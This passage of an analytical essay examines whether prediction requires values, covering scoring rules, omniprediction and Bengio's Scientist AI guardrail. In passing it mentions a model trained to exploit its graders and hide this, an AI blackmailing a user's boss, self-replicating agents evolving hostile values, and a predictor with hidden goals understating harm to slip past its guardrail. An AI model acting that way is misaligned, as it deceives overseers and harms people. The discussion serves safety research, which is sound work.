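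The endless regress isn't inevitable either. In Heylighen's account of evolution, an animal spits out a bitter berry without first working out that bitterness is relevant, because natural selection eliminated animals that swallowed such things. Training can shape a neural network's filter similarly, by adjusting the network after each error. The designers still choose the data and decide what counts as an error, as Jaeger and colleagues would point out, but those choices don't give the network a stake in anything.

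### A filter for predicting well

Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences", meaning criteria that rank some options above others. On that definition, anything that consistently picks some possibilities over others has values, including a spam filter. It is then almost trivially true that finding what is relevant requires values, but the definition leaves open whose values they are and what they favour.

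Finding what is relevant might require valuing nothing except accurate prediction. Heylighen's own description is that a language model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next word, and that training strengthens whatever connections led to a successful prediction. Its attention mechanism learns to give more weight to the earlier words that help most. A network trained in the same way on tide records would learn to give weight to the reading from about twelve hours earlier, which helps predict the tide regardless of anyone's moral views.

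Heylighen could reply that the aim of predicting well doesn't determine what to predict. Heylighen and Beigi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Is Essential for Consciousness*, borrow a philosopher's example of a railway timetable, which predicts when each train will reach each city but not which city you want to visit. A system that aimed only for accuracy might even avoid interesting subjects. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the *dark-room problem*: if creatures act to minimise surprise, as some theories hold, why don't they simply avoid stimulation? Similarly, if the hospital's software could choose what to predict, and was 99% accurate about the corridor lights but only 70% accurate about which patients would get worse, it would choose the lights.

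Supporters of *active inference*, one such theory, answer that a hungry animal's brain predicts that the animal will eat, and the animal acts to make the prediction true. Heylighen and Beigi think that calling such preferences predictions is closer to an abuse of language than to an explanation. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that neither active inference nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance.

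This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system can work out what deserves its attention by prediction alone. But the timetable example fits poorly with the claim that prediction and valuation are inseparable, for which Heylighen cites this same paper. Passengers to different cities can use the same timetable, and it would be just as accurate if none of them wanted to travel. As with a map service, the users' interests determined what was forecast but not whether the forecast was accurate.

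### Chess without human values

DeepMind's MuZero learned which chess moves were worth examining by playing against itself with the goal of winning. It did not need to care about human welfare to do this. In one variant of chess, players try to lose all their pieces. A program trained on that variant would learn to look for sacrifices that an ordinary player would dismiss, and it could become just as skilled, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. Each goal can produce a filter that suits it.

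In Heylighen's defence, chess is unusual in that its rules fix in advance which facts could matter, so a chess program never has to consider whether a smell of smoke is relevant. Heylighen notes that heuristics for one kind of problem don't obviously work for others, and MuZero's success doesn't show that a system without human values could work out what is relevant in a hospital. But such a system might fail because it lacked broad experience, rather than because it lacked human values. Language models acquired both from the same texts, so their success doesn't show which of the two was responsible for it.

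He could also point out that MuZero's knowledge is specific to its goal. If its programmers wanted it to lose all its pieces instead, it would play badly until they retrained it. In this sense knowledge and values are hard to separate, which is a problem for anyone who imagines a mind with a detachable list of goals. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't require such a list. It is only the claim that intelligence could go with either goal, which would be true even if each goal needed a separate program.

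### Acting on other priorities

Heylighen's case against the thesis rests mainly on how language models generate text. A model completing "Killing innocent people is" will probably produce "wrong", because that is what people usually write. He argues that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will never propose making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. On this view, a model selects steps that are plausible and acceptable as well as useful for the final goal.

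But which continuation is plausible depends on the context. To predict crime novels and trial transcripts, a model has to learn how murderers plan and what they say, and a prompt written in a murderer's voice makes a cruel continuation much more likely. Human text contains many sets of priorities, and the prompt or later training affects which ones a model follows. The model that Anthropic's researchers trained to exploit its graders and hide this aim had also learned from human text. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that language models have become much more capable in three years, while concerns about sycophancy and unsafe use of tools persist.

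Heylighen concedes that an AI trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, though he thinks training can prevent this. He also warns that AI agents able to copy themselves with variations could evolve values that conflict with ours, and that their intelligence would make them more dangerous than a computer virus. If such agents are possible, high intelligence can exist without human values, as the orthogonality thesis implies.

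His view is easier to defend as a claim about what is likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that language models show a high degree of moral understanding. In one well-known kind of failure, a simple program that should open chests learns to collect keys instead. Any current language model could explain why that is a mistake, and the paper finds no known failure of this kind that comes close to the scale needed for a catastrophe. The last example of Hibbard's smiles showed that a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, but training on human text could still make humane goals more likely. That is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes to mean that a system's intelligence doesn't *guarantee* any particular final goal.

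Heylighen also argues that a single-minded AI would be overwhelmed. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of hazards, such as rust, termites, nesting birds and meteorites. It would also have to consider how its solutions interact, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but risks rust. The same argument would apply equally to a hospital that wants to reduce infections. Nobody can list every route by which an infection might spread, but staff prevent many infections by dealing with the most likely routes. An AI could pursue paperclips in the same way, using ordinary human knowledge, much as an embezzler notices the same weaknesses in a set of accounts as an honest auditor does. Heylighen's argument works against an AI that calculates the best possible plan, but an AI with a terrible goal would still be dangerous if its plan were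 only good enough.

### Three meanings of "value"

Heylighen's broad definition covers what keeps an organism alive, what lowers a predictor's errors and what people morally care about. These can conflict. An animal that stayed in a dark room would make few prediction errors but would starve. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) draw a related contrast in *Generating meaning* between organisms, whose models of the world help to control the interactions that keep them alive, and generative AI, whose models are passive. Most people would also think a patient's humiliation mattered even if it didn't threaten anyone's survival or help to predict anything.

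The argument from the number of possibilities supports the claim that a predictor needs some way of favouring certain possibilities over others. Survival explains where organisms got theirs, but language models are good evidence that something else can provide it, at least well enough to produce useful answers. The argument best supports the second of the three meanings, because a predictor can learn what to attend to by lowering its prediction error once people have chosen the data and the question.

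It doesn't show that intelligence requires moral concern. A model trained only on a hospital's waiting times and test results might forecast both very well while learning almost nothing about humiliation. Someone who cares about humiliation would have to ask the hospital to record it.

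## One forecast for many users with different values

Once the hospital has decided what to record, it could separate forecasting from valuing by having the forecaster publish probabilities. Each user would then combine them with their own values, as Jeffrey proposed for science. If the probabilities are right, the forecaster doesn't need to know what the users value.

### Prediction and judgement

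*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) bases an economic model on this division of labour. It treats recent advances in AI as improvements in prediction, which gives a decision-maker information about her situation. She also needs *judgement*, the paper's term for the effort of working out what each action would be worth to her in each situation.

In their example, a bank has to approve or refuse a credit card transaction that may be fraudulent. Because the bank can't be certain, it needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs 10 and approving a fraud costs 490. The bank should then refuse the transaction if the probability of fraud is above 2%. Another bank could use the same fraud detector but put the cost of refusing an honest customer at 210, because its customers leave after a single refusal. It should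 refuse only if the probability is above 30%.

In the model, prediction and judgement often make each other more valuable. Suppose a safe action is worth 6, and a risky one is worth either 10 or 0. There are two equally likely situations, and in each the risky action has a 50% chance of being worth 10. With no information, the decision-maker should choose the safe action and get 6. A perfect prediction of the situation doesn't help her, because she still doesn't know what the risky action is worth in it. With judgement alone, she knows what the risky action is worth in both situations but not which one she is in, so she takes it only if it is worth 10 in both, and gets 7 on average. With both judgement and prediction, she takes it whenever it is worth 10, and gets 8 on average.

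Agrawal and colleagues assume that judgement "is not a prediction problem", because in 2017 no AI could infer a person's utility function outside simple experiments. Language models have since learned a great deal about what people want, so the assumption now looks too strong. But the division between prediction and judgement doesn't depend on it. One program could estimate the bank's losses and another the probability of fraud, and the bank could revise either without changing the other. A bigger difficulty is that the model takes the list of situations as given, while a forecaster needs a way to produce or obtain that list.

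### Scores that reward honest probabilities

If forecasters don't need to know their users' values, people should be able to grade them without using those values either. A *proper scoring rule* grades probability forecasts in such a way that a forecaster expects the best score if she states the probability she believes. The Brier score is a common example. It is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and she says *q*, her expected score is:

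*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is her excess score, which is zero only if *q* equals *p*. Without the squares, the rule would reward dishonesty. If the true probability is 30%, the expected absolute difference is 0.42 for a forecaster who says 30% and only 0.30 for one who says 0%.

Each proper score reflects somebody's values, though it may look neutral. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) explains that almost any decision problem produces a proper score. The forecaster's score is the loss a user incurs by acting on the forecast as if it were true. True probabilities lead the user to her best action, so no other forecast has a better expected score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) also gives the converse, that every proper score is the loss of some possible user.

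Someone who can pay a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L* should pay if the probability of the loss is above *C*/*L*, which is her threshold. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, with some technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of the losses of users with different thresholds. No weight is negative. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026).

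Choosing a score therefore means choosing which users' losses count most, which is easy to do by accident. Researchers often grade medical classifiers by the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) cites a proof that, for a calibrated classifier, this measure amounts to a particular, undesirable weighting of the costs of errors.

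### Two flood forecasters

Suppose a town has two equally common kinds of day, with flood probabilities of 0.10 and 0.60. A flood costs each resident 100 unless they have paid for protection that day. Two forecasters are available, and both are imperfect.

| | Truth | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on low-risk days | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability on high-risk days | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
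| Extra loss per low-risk day if protection costs 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Extra loss per high-risk day if protection costs 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average excess Brier score | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0200 |
| Average excess logarithmic score | 0 | 0.0422 | 0.0405 |

On a low-risk day, an unprotected resident loses 10 on average, so a resident who can buy protection for 5 should buy it. If she trusts A, she expects to lose only 2 and doesn't buy it. On a high-risk day, an unprotected resident loses 60 on average, so even a resident who has to pay 50 for protection should buy it. If he trusts B, he expects to lose only 40 and doesn't buy it.

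More generally, residents whose protection costs between 2 and 10 do better with B, and those whose protection costs between 40 and 60 do better with A. Everyone else does equally well with either. A is much better by the Brier score, while B is slightly better by the logarithmic score. Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. A town that can afford only one forecaster therefore has to choose between the scores based on its residents' protection costs.

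A perfect forecaster would serve everybody, so the residents' interests conflict only because A and B make mistakes, as the approximation claim would lead us to expect. But the town could get perfect forecasts by using B on low-risk days and A on high-risk days. A single imperfect forecaster may also be able to serve each user as well as whichever rival suits that user best.

### Omnipredictors

Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced *omniprediction* in 2022 to describe such a forecaster. It is nearly the opposite of value equivalence, in which a model keeps only what it needs for one reward. The definition requires a set of loss functions, which stand for the possible users, and a set of rivals, each of which is a rule for choosing an action from the available data *x*. It also requires a small margin ε. Let *y* be what happens, *p*(*x*) the forecast, and *a*(*q*) the action that would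 minimise a user's expected loss if the probability were *q*. As Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, define it, *p* is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function ℓ in the set:

E[ℓ(*a*(*p*(*x*)), *y*)] ≤ (smallest E[ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*)] for any rival *h*) + ε

Anyone who acts on the forecast as if it were true will do at most ε worse, on average, than they would with the rival that is best for them. Every user gets the same forecast, even though the best rival can differ from user to user.

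Giving everyone the true probabilities would be better still, but *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) explains why this is usually unrealistic. If the risk can depend on ten measurements in any gradual way, halving the forecaster's error can take about 4,000 times as much data. Doing about as well as the best of a limited set of formulas, such as all linear ones, is much easier.

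The usual way to build an omnipredictor relies on an imaginary world in which the forecasts are true by construction, so that a forecast of 30% means a flood really does have a 30% chance. In that world, no user can do better than to act on the forecast. The forecast is also good enough in the real world if each user's average loss from following it, and from following a rival, is nearly the same in both worlds. If neither loss differs by more than ε/2, following the forecast adds at most ε to a user's average loss compared with following a rival.

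A form of calibration covers the users who follow the forecast. For those who follow a rival, the forecaster needs *multiaccuracy*, which means that its errors are almost uncorrelated with a list of tests derived from the losses and rivals. Forecasts would fail this requirement if, for example, they were ten percentage points too low, on average, on days when one rival recommends sandbags. An algorithm can start with crude forecasts and repeatedly find and correct such failures. Each correction reduces the remaining error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

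Such a forecaster can be far from perfect. Suppose the town's only other forecasters each give the same forecast every day. Floods happen on 35% of days overall, so a forecaster who always says 35% is at least as good for every user as any of those rivals. Now suppose half the days are high-risk, and she correctly says 60% on those days but 35% on low-risk days. She is still at least as good for every user as any rival, because she is right on high-risk days and no worse than the constant 35% forecast on the others. But her average forecast is 47.5%, although floods happen on only 35% of days.

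*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to prove that an omnipredictor doesn't have to be calibrated or even right on average. Moving any of an omnipredictor's forecasts towards the truth can only help its users, but moving only the ones that are too low makes the average too high.

### The cost of serving everyone

Before 2025, serving many users seemed to require far more data than serving one. A general method from 2023 needed roughly 1/ε¹⁰ examples, where ε is the margin of error, compared with about 1/ε² for a single known loss function. Halving the margin therefore took about 1,000 times as much data for many users, compared with four times as much for one. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed for many users to almost the number needed for one. Their result covers all bounded losses that are convex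 or proper, and many others.

Their forecaster relies on random choices. Gibbs and Tibshirani achieved the same rate without randomness, for all bounded proper losses. They also proved that any method aiming for both full calibration and multiaccuracy needs more data than omniprediction does. Halving the margin with such a method takes at least 5.7 times as much data, rather than four times as much.

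These results assume that future days will resemble past ones. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, October 2026) drops that assumption. Its forecaster makes one forecast a day, and the weather may follow any pattern, even one that an opponent designs to mislead the forecaster. The paper measures the forecaster's *regret*, a user's total extra loss over *T* days compared with the best rival. For a forecaster to be useful in the long run, regret must grow more slowly than *T*.

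| Users the forecaster must serve | How regret grows over *T* days |
|---|---|
| A finite list of bounded losses | about √*T* |
| A finite list of mixable proper losses | stays below a fixed limit |
| All mixable proper losses | about *T*^(1/3) |
| All bounded proper losses | at least *T*/12 in the worst case |

In Schervish's terms, a proper loss is *mixable* if its weight at each threshold is no more than some fixed multiple of the logarithmic score's. The Brier and logarithmic scores are mixable, but the loss of a single resident with a sharp threshold isn't, because all its weight is at that threshold.

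The last row shows that no forecaster can serve every possible user in this setting, even against only two rivals. Okoroafor and colleagues also have a result for these losses, but it requires the rivals' forecasts to come from a fixed finite list, such as whole percentages. Liu and colleagues show that some such restriction is unavoidable. The opponent in their argument can ensure that, whatever the weather, one rival would have been perfect for some user, whose threshold separates that rival's forecasts on flood days from its forecasts on dry days. Nobody can identify that user until the days are over.

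The two kinds of resident in the flood example could avoid this problem by announcing their thresholds of 0.05 and 0.50 in advance. That would put them on a finite list, for which regret grows only as √*T*. The list can be very long, because the limit on regret depends on the logarithm of its length. With 100 rivals, going from one user to a million only doubles the limit. Knowing something about users' values in advance therefore helps a great deal in the hardest setting, but the forecaster doesn't have to favour any of them.

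### Forecasters of limited size

The approximation claim is about limited models, so an omnipredictor's size matters as well as the amount of data it needs. In *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) studied forecasters that reduce the data to a few weighted sums. For example, a flood forecaster might add three times the rainfall to twice the river level. Each rival they compare these forecasters with bases its action on such a sum, and the best weights may differ between users.

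Bateni and colleagues proved that a forecaster with a single weighted sum doesn't have to choose between these users if the event either happens or doesn't. A single sum, together with a curve that converts it into a probability, can match the best rival for every loss in a broad family. With *K* possible outcomes, *K* − 1 sums are enough. In the worst case a forecaster needs that many, or one per measurement if there are fewer than *K* − 1 measurements. If it has fewer sums than it needs, its users lose an amount that depends on the variance of what it leaves out, much as the hospital's analyst did when her model could track only one quantity.

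This weakens the approximation claim considerably. A small forecaster can serve many users at once at least as well as rivals that use the same number of sums, but its curve gives it a flexibility that the rivals lack. Among forecasters that have both a sum and a curve, the best one for a resident who pays 5 may still differ from the best one for a resident who pays 50. The approximation claim is about which model is best, so it remains true, but it matters less. The theorem also shows only that a suitable forecaster exists, and finding it may take a lot of computation.

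### Choices that remain

Omniprediction requires someone to decide first what to predict. All the residents in the example care about the same event and differ only in what protection costs them. In a real town, a shopkeeper might care about ten centimetres of water in the street, and a farmer about a field that stays wet for a week. Neither could work out the probability they need from the other's. The hospital could publish one probability of a missed stroke for each patient, and the council, the insurer and the patients could all use it, however much they mind missed strokes, but it would contain no information about privacy. The analyst's original choice between waiting times and stroke delays was also a choice of what to predict, and an omnipredictor for either one wouldn't make that choice for her.

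The strength of the guarantee also depends on which rivals are chosen. Suppose floods happen on exactly half of all days, according to a rule too complicated for any rival to capture. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a forecaster who says 50% every day is then close to being an omnipredictor for a wide class of losses. A resident whose protection costs 50 would lose an average of 50 a day with this forecaster, whether or not she buys protection. With perfect forecasts, she would buy protection only on flood days and lose an average of 25 a day. Whoever chooses the rivals doesn't have to favour any user but does need some idea of which patterns a good forecaster ought to catch. If the rivals are all simple formulas, people who depend on complicated patterns will get little from the guarantee.

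How small the margin should be depends on the stakes, as it did for predictions of the panel's verdict. Suppose the margin, ε, is 1% of the most a user could lose in a day. The forecast may then be worse than the best rival by up to 1 a day for a resident who could lose 100, and by up to 10,000 a day for a chemical plant that could lose a million. Reducing the plant's figure to 1 would require a margin 10,000 times smaller, which takes about 100 million times as much data at the best known rate.

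### When there are many possible outcomes

A forecaster who wants to avoid choosing what to predict could try to predict everything that any user might care about. But twenty yes-or-no consequences have about a million combinations, and users may care about the combinations themselves. For instance, a missed stroke and a broken scanner together may be much worse than the sum of their separate harms.

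Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, give a method for *k* outcomes that needs about (1/ε)^(*k*+1) examples. With a margin ε of 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, this is 10,000 examples for three outcomes and 100 billion for ten. Bateni and colleagues need fewer examples for a narrower family of losses, about 1/ε² for two or three outcomes and (1/ε)^(*k*−1) for four or more, which is a billion for ten.

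It isn't clear that this exponential growth is necessary. Hu and colleagues call it inevitable only for methods that, like theirs, achieve omniprediction through calibration and multiaccuracy. They rely on a theorem in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) about how large a forecaster must be, as a computer circuit, to satisfy both conditions. The theorem puts no lower limit on the data that omniprediction needs, and Casacuberta and colleagues showed that an omnipredictor doesn't have to be calibrated. The theorem also depends on a loss function that is very hard to compute. If the relevant calculations for every loss are easy, Hu and Vadhan can build a suitable forecaster whose size grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes.

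Bateni and colleagues prove only that at least about 1/ε² examples are needed, which is roughly 100 in the ten-outcome case where their method needs a billion. They describe the true rate for four or more outcomes as an open question. They also identify a special arrangement of the data for which about 1/ε² examples are enough, however many outcomes there are. The best general methods found so far need exponentially many examples, but a better method might avoid this.

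Other methods make the task easier by using information about what users want. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, consider a finite list of losses and rivals. Their upper bound on regret is about √*T* times the square root of the logarithm of the number of loss–rival pairs, and doesn't include the number of outcomes.

Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, instead restrict the form of users' values. Their forecaster predicts several continuous quantities, such as amounts of different goods. If users' losses are assumed only to change gradually with those quantities, the data needed grow exponentially with the number of quantities. The growth is only polynomial if every user's values have constant elasticity of substitution, a standard economic form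 in which more of one good can make up for less of another. If users want goods only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, the data needed still grow exponentially with the number of goods.

A hospital could use Farina and Perdomo's approach by asking a thousand people for their loss functions and building one forecaster for all of them, without deciding whose values were right. But with twenty yes-or-no consequences, each person would have to say how bad every action would be in each of about a million combinations. Nobody could do that by hand, so the hospital would need a simpler description of each person's values, and any mistakes in that description would carry over into the guarantee.

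## A predictor without goals, asked about harm

An omnipredictor covers only outcomes listed in advance. Scientist AI, the most developed current proposal for a purely factual predictor, would accept any statement in ordinary language and give the probability that it is true. Its main advocate, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. LawZero wants to use the predictor first as a *guardrail* that blocks actions proposed by other AI systems if those actions are too likely to cause harm. This is a hard test for a purely factual predictor because what counts as "harm" seems to depend on values.

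### Claims as evidence

Bengio and colleagues proposed a "disinterested" predictor called Scientist AI. Most of its training text would be turned into records of who said what, and only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs would count as facts. If a brochure claims that the triage software is as safe as an experienced nurse, the data would record only that the manufacturer published this claim on a certain date.

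The predictor has to explain such records, and one explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true. Suppose it first gives the brochure's claim a 30% probability. The manufacturer would make the claim with a probability of 99% if it is true and 90% if it is false, so by Bayes' rule the brochure raises the claim's probability only to 32%. If an independent hospital would make the same claim with a probability of 90% if it is true and 10% if it is false, the hospital's report would raise the claim's probability from 30% to 79%.

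Training pushes the predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from some starting beliefs and all the data:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ P(*y* | *x*, *D*)

Here *Q* is the predictor's answer, *y* is the statement, *x* is the context the user supplies and *D* is the training data. For hard questions, a second component suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, which people can also read. The predictor gives each statement a probability and uses these probabilities to improve its answer.

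### Training without a stake in the outcome

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* warns that a predictor with a way to influence events may make its own forecasts come true, as the program that forecast a patient's death did. Scientist AI would be rewarded in training only for fitting a fixed set of past data, never for the effects of its own answers. Bengio and his co-authors call this *consequence-invariance*. The predictor could still forecast what would happen if it gave a certain answer, but it would not score better for making anything happen.

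A formal version of the condition requires training to treat two futures alike if the starting beliefs can't distinguish them. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves left or right along a line, and the predictor's published forecasts influence which way it moves. If the predictor has this symmetry, any pull to the right at one place comes with an equal pull to the left at the mirror-image place, so the predictor can't steer the point to +5 from every starting position. It could still steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some targets.

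More than one forecast can be accurate when publishing a forecast changes what people do. Suppose pharmacies stock up on a drug when they expect a shortage. If the system publishes a 10% chance of a shortage, few of them stock up and the chance stays at 10%. If it publishes 90%, they empty the warehouses and the chance becomes 90%. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to ordinary code outside the predictor. People can inspect this code, and it might pick the forecast with the lower risk of harm. A value judgement can therefore determine which probability the public sees, even though the predictor makes none.

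### Blocking answers and actions

The outside code also runs the guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event, *H*. Before releasing an answer, the code gets two probabilities from the predictor: the probability of *H* if it releases the answer, and the probability if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if

logit P(*H* | release) − logit P(*H* | withhold) ≥ α

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), known as the log-odds, and α is a threshold that the designers choose.

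In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% probability to the steps working, and a 30% probability to *H* if the user is told this. If the probability of *H* would otherwise have been 1%, answering raises its log-odds by about 3.7. If the threshold is lower than that, the user gets a message that no prediction is available.

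The code could check an AI agent's actions in a similar way. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the code compares these estimates with limits people have set.

### The safety theorem

A predictor might accidentally develop hidden goals during training and understate the risk of harm to achieve them. The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of this. In the paper, a predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H*, over the whole period of use, by more than a second limit that the designers set.

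The theorem groups all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the Bayesian posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are still random. Let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share within a group. Then, at every stage of training:

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

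If no group starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short because the share in each group can't exceed *C* × *R*, so the average across groups can't either. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder. Neither can be calculated directly, so Bengio and colleagues give informal arguments. Sampling many predictors could show that a proposed value of *R* is too low, but it couldn't prove that the true value is low enough.

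The paper argues, about *R*, that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. It imagines a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. For this harm to occur, the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 moments as safe. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that would make all of them is 10^−20,000.

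But mistakes about values are unlikely to be independent. A predictor that took "harm" to mean physical injury would misjudge all 10,000 moments for the same reason, so the share could be closer to 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper acknowledges that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous. It argues that these misunderstandings should be rare because they would conflict with other things the predictor has learned, such as how people paraphrase and contradict claims about harm. This is plausible for crude mistakes about common words, but less plausible for subtle mistakes.

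The argument about *C* is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. This is the main benefit of consequence-invariance, and it doesn't depend on which event the designers choose as *H*.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior perfectly. Even then, small risks could add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of *H* by 1%, which a typical threshold might allow, a one-in-a-million risk would grow to about 2%.

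The theorem covers only hidden goals within the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also excludes attempts to manipulate the training data, and doesn't establish that the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard. It measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so if the posterior underestimates a hazard, a predictor that makes the same mistake doesn't count as dangerous.

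### How the designers specify harm

Bengio and colleagues describe *H* as a "designer-specified event" and call the choice of event "an important and very difficult normative question" that they don't try to resolve. They add that anyone who could define harm without leaving loopholes for an AI to find would arguably have solved the alignment problem already. Their theorem doesn't need such a definition, because it applies to whatever event the designers choose. But a hospital needs a guardrail for the right event, and the theorem provides no way to identify that event.

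Even a small change in wording can determine whether the guardrail detects a harm. Suppose the hospital misses 20 strokes a year on average, and the triage software would raise this to 32. If *H* is "staff miss at least one stroke this year", its probability is above 99.9999% with or without the software. The paper caps probabilities at a small distance from 0 and 1 to keep the log-odds finite. With a cap of one in a million, both probabilities are reduced to the same value, so the guardrail registers no increase and allows the software. If *H* is "staff miss at least 30 strokes this year", its probability rises from about 2% to 66%. The predictor is right in both cases, but the guardrail can detect the extra missed strokes only with the second wording.

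The authors write that the choice of *H* affects only the guardrail and their analysis, but it also affects training, because they require training to give enough weight to the questions about *H* that the guardrail will use. With unlimited computing power this would make no difference, since the best possible predictor is the same however the questions are weighted. A real network will make errors, and the weights will influence which ones remain, as we would expect from the approximation claim. Someone must also decide what counts as harm before a guardrail can specialise in predicting it. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that this specialisation might let a guardrail use less computing power than the system it checks.

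### Thresholds and vague cases

In the same interview, Bengio called the threshold "a normative choice" that society should make, depending on the kind of harm. Lu and Bengio also leave it to people to define unacceptable harms, risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval.

Measuring risk in log-odds is also a choice. An answer that raises the probability of a death from one in a million to one in 100,000 multiplies the odds by ten, as does one that raises it from 50% to 91%. The guardrail treats the two alike, although the second adds about 45,000 times as much to the expected number of deaths. Someone who mainly fears rare catastrophes might want this, while someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would prefer a limit in percentage points.

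The formula also leaves out benefits unrelated to *H*. If *H* covers only poisonings, the system might refuse to tell a doctor how much of a drug is toxic, even if the answer would help her treat a patient in pain. In an emergency department, withholding an answer is often risky. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and say that situations where it is risky need a separate analysis.

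For vague cases, the proposal relies on the predictor's uncertainty. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that other attempts at provably safe AI need a mathematical formula for harm, which he thinks is essentially impossible to write for human affairs. His system would use the ordinary word "harm" instead. If a description of harm has several meanings, the predictor should hedge between them, and the guardrail will then probably block the action.

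Suppose an action has a 90% probability of humiliating a patient and a 0.1% probability of injuring her, and the designers' guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% probability of harm. If the predictor assigns a 50% probability to "harm" including humiliation, its probability of harm is about 45%, and the guardrail blocks the action. If it assigns 2% instead, its probability of harm is only about 1.9%, and the action goes ahead. Hedging therefore protects people only if their understanding of harm is fairly common. It could also block many actions, since almost any action is harmful in somebody's view.

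### Errors that calibration leaves uncorrected

No future observation will show whether "harm" included humiliation, so nobody can check that 2% as they would check a forecast of rain. The designers could ask more people what they mean by the word, but if people disagree, the extra answers will only give a more accurate measure of the disagreement.

Calibration also doesn't depend on how serious each harm is. Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 would kill a patient and 50 would delete a day's car-park records, and the designers have included both outcomes in *H*. One guardrail gives every fatal action a 100% chance of harm and all the others 0.5%. Another gives 100% to every action that would delete the records and 0.5% to all the others. Both are perfectly calibrated, and they get the same score on any proper scoring rule for *H*. If each guardrail blocks actions with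 more than a 5% chance of harm, the first prevents all 50 deaths and the second prevents none.

A predictor that matched the posterior would recognise both kinds of action if the data were good enough, but the paper's guarantee holds only as data and computing power grow. Until then, according to the paper, the predictor may make confident mistakes on unusual questions. Training makes these mistakes rarer, but they can still be harmful, like those of the program that was wrong in only 1% of cases but always about the panel's goal.

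### Correct answers to an incomplete list

Suppose the hospital puts an AI agent in charge of reducing queues, with Scientist AI as its guardrail. The designers define *H* as any of three events: a death caused by delay, a lasting injury caused by delay, or an unlawful disclosure of a patient's records. The agent proposes a kiosk that asks arriving patients to say their symptoms aloud in the waiting room. The table gives the correct probability of each event over the next year.

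| | Without the kiosk | With the kiosk | In the definition of *H*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies because of a delay | 10% | 7% | Yes |
| A patient suffers a lasting injury because of a delay | 30% | 24% | Yes |
| The hospital unlawfully discloses records | 2% | 2% | Yes |
| More than 1,000 patients feel humiliated at check-in | 1% | 95% | No |

The kiosk lowers the risk of *H*, so the guardrail approves it. No law forbids it, because the patients reveal the information themselves. Over the year, 3,000 people have to describe incontinence, infections or a partner's violence in front of strangers. The predictor had no hidden goal and made no mistake, and it would have given the 95% figure if anyone had asked.

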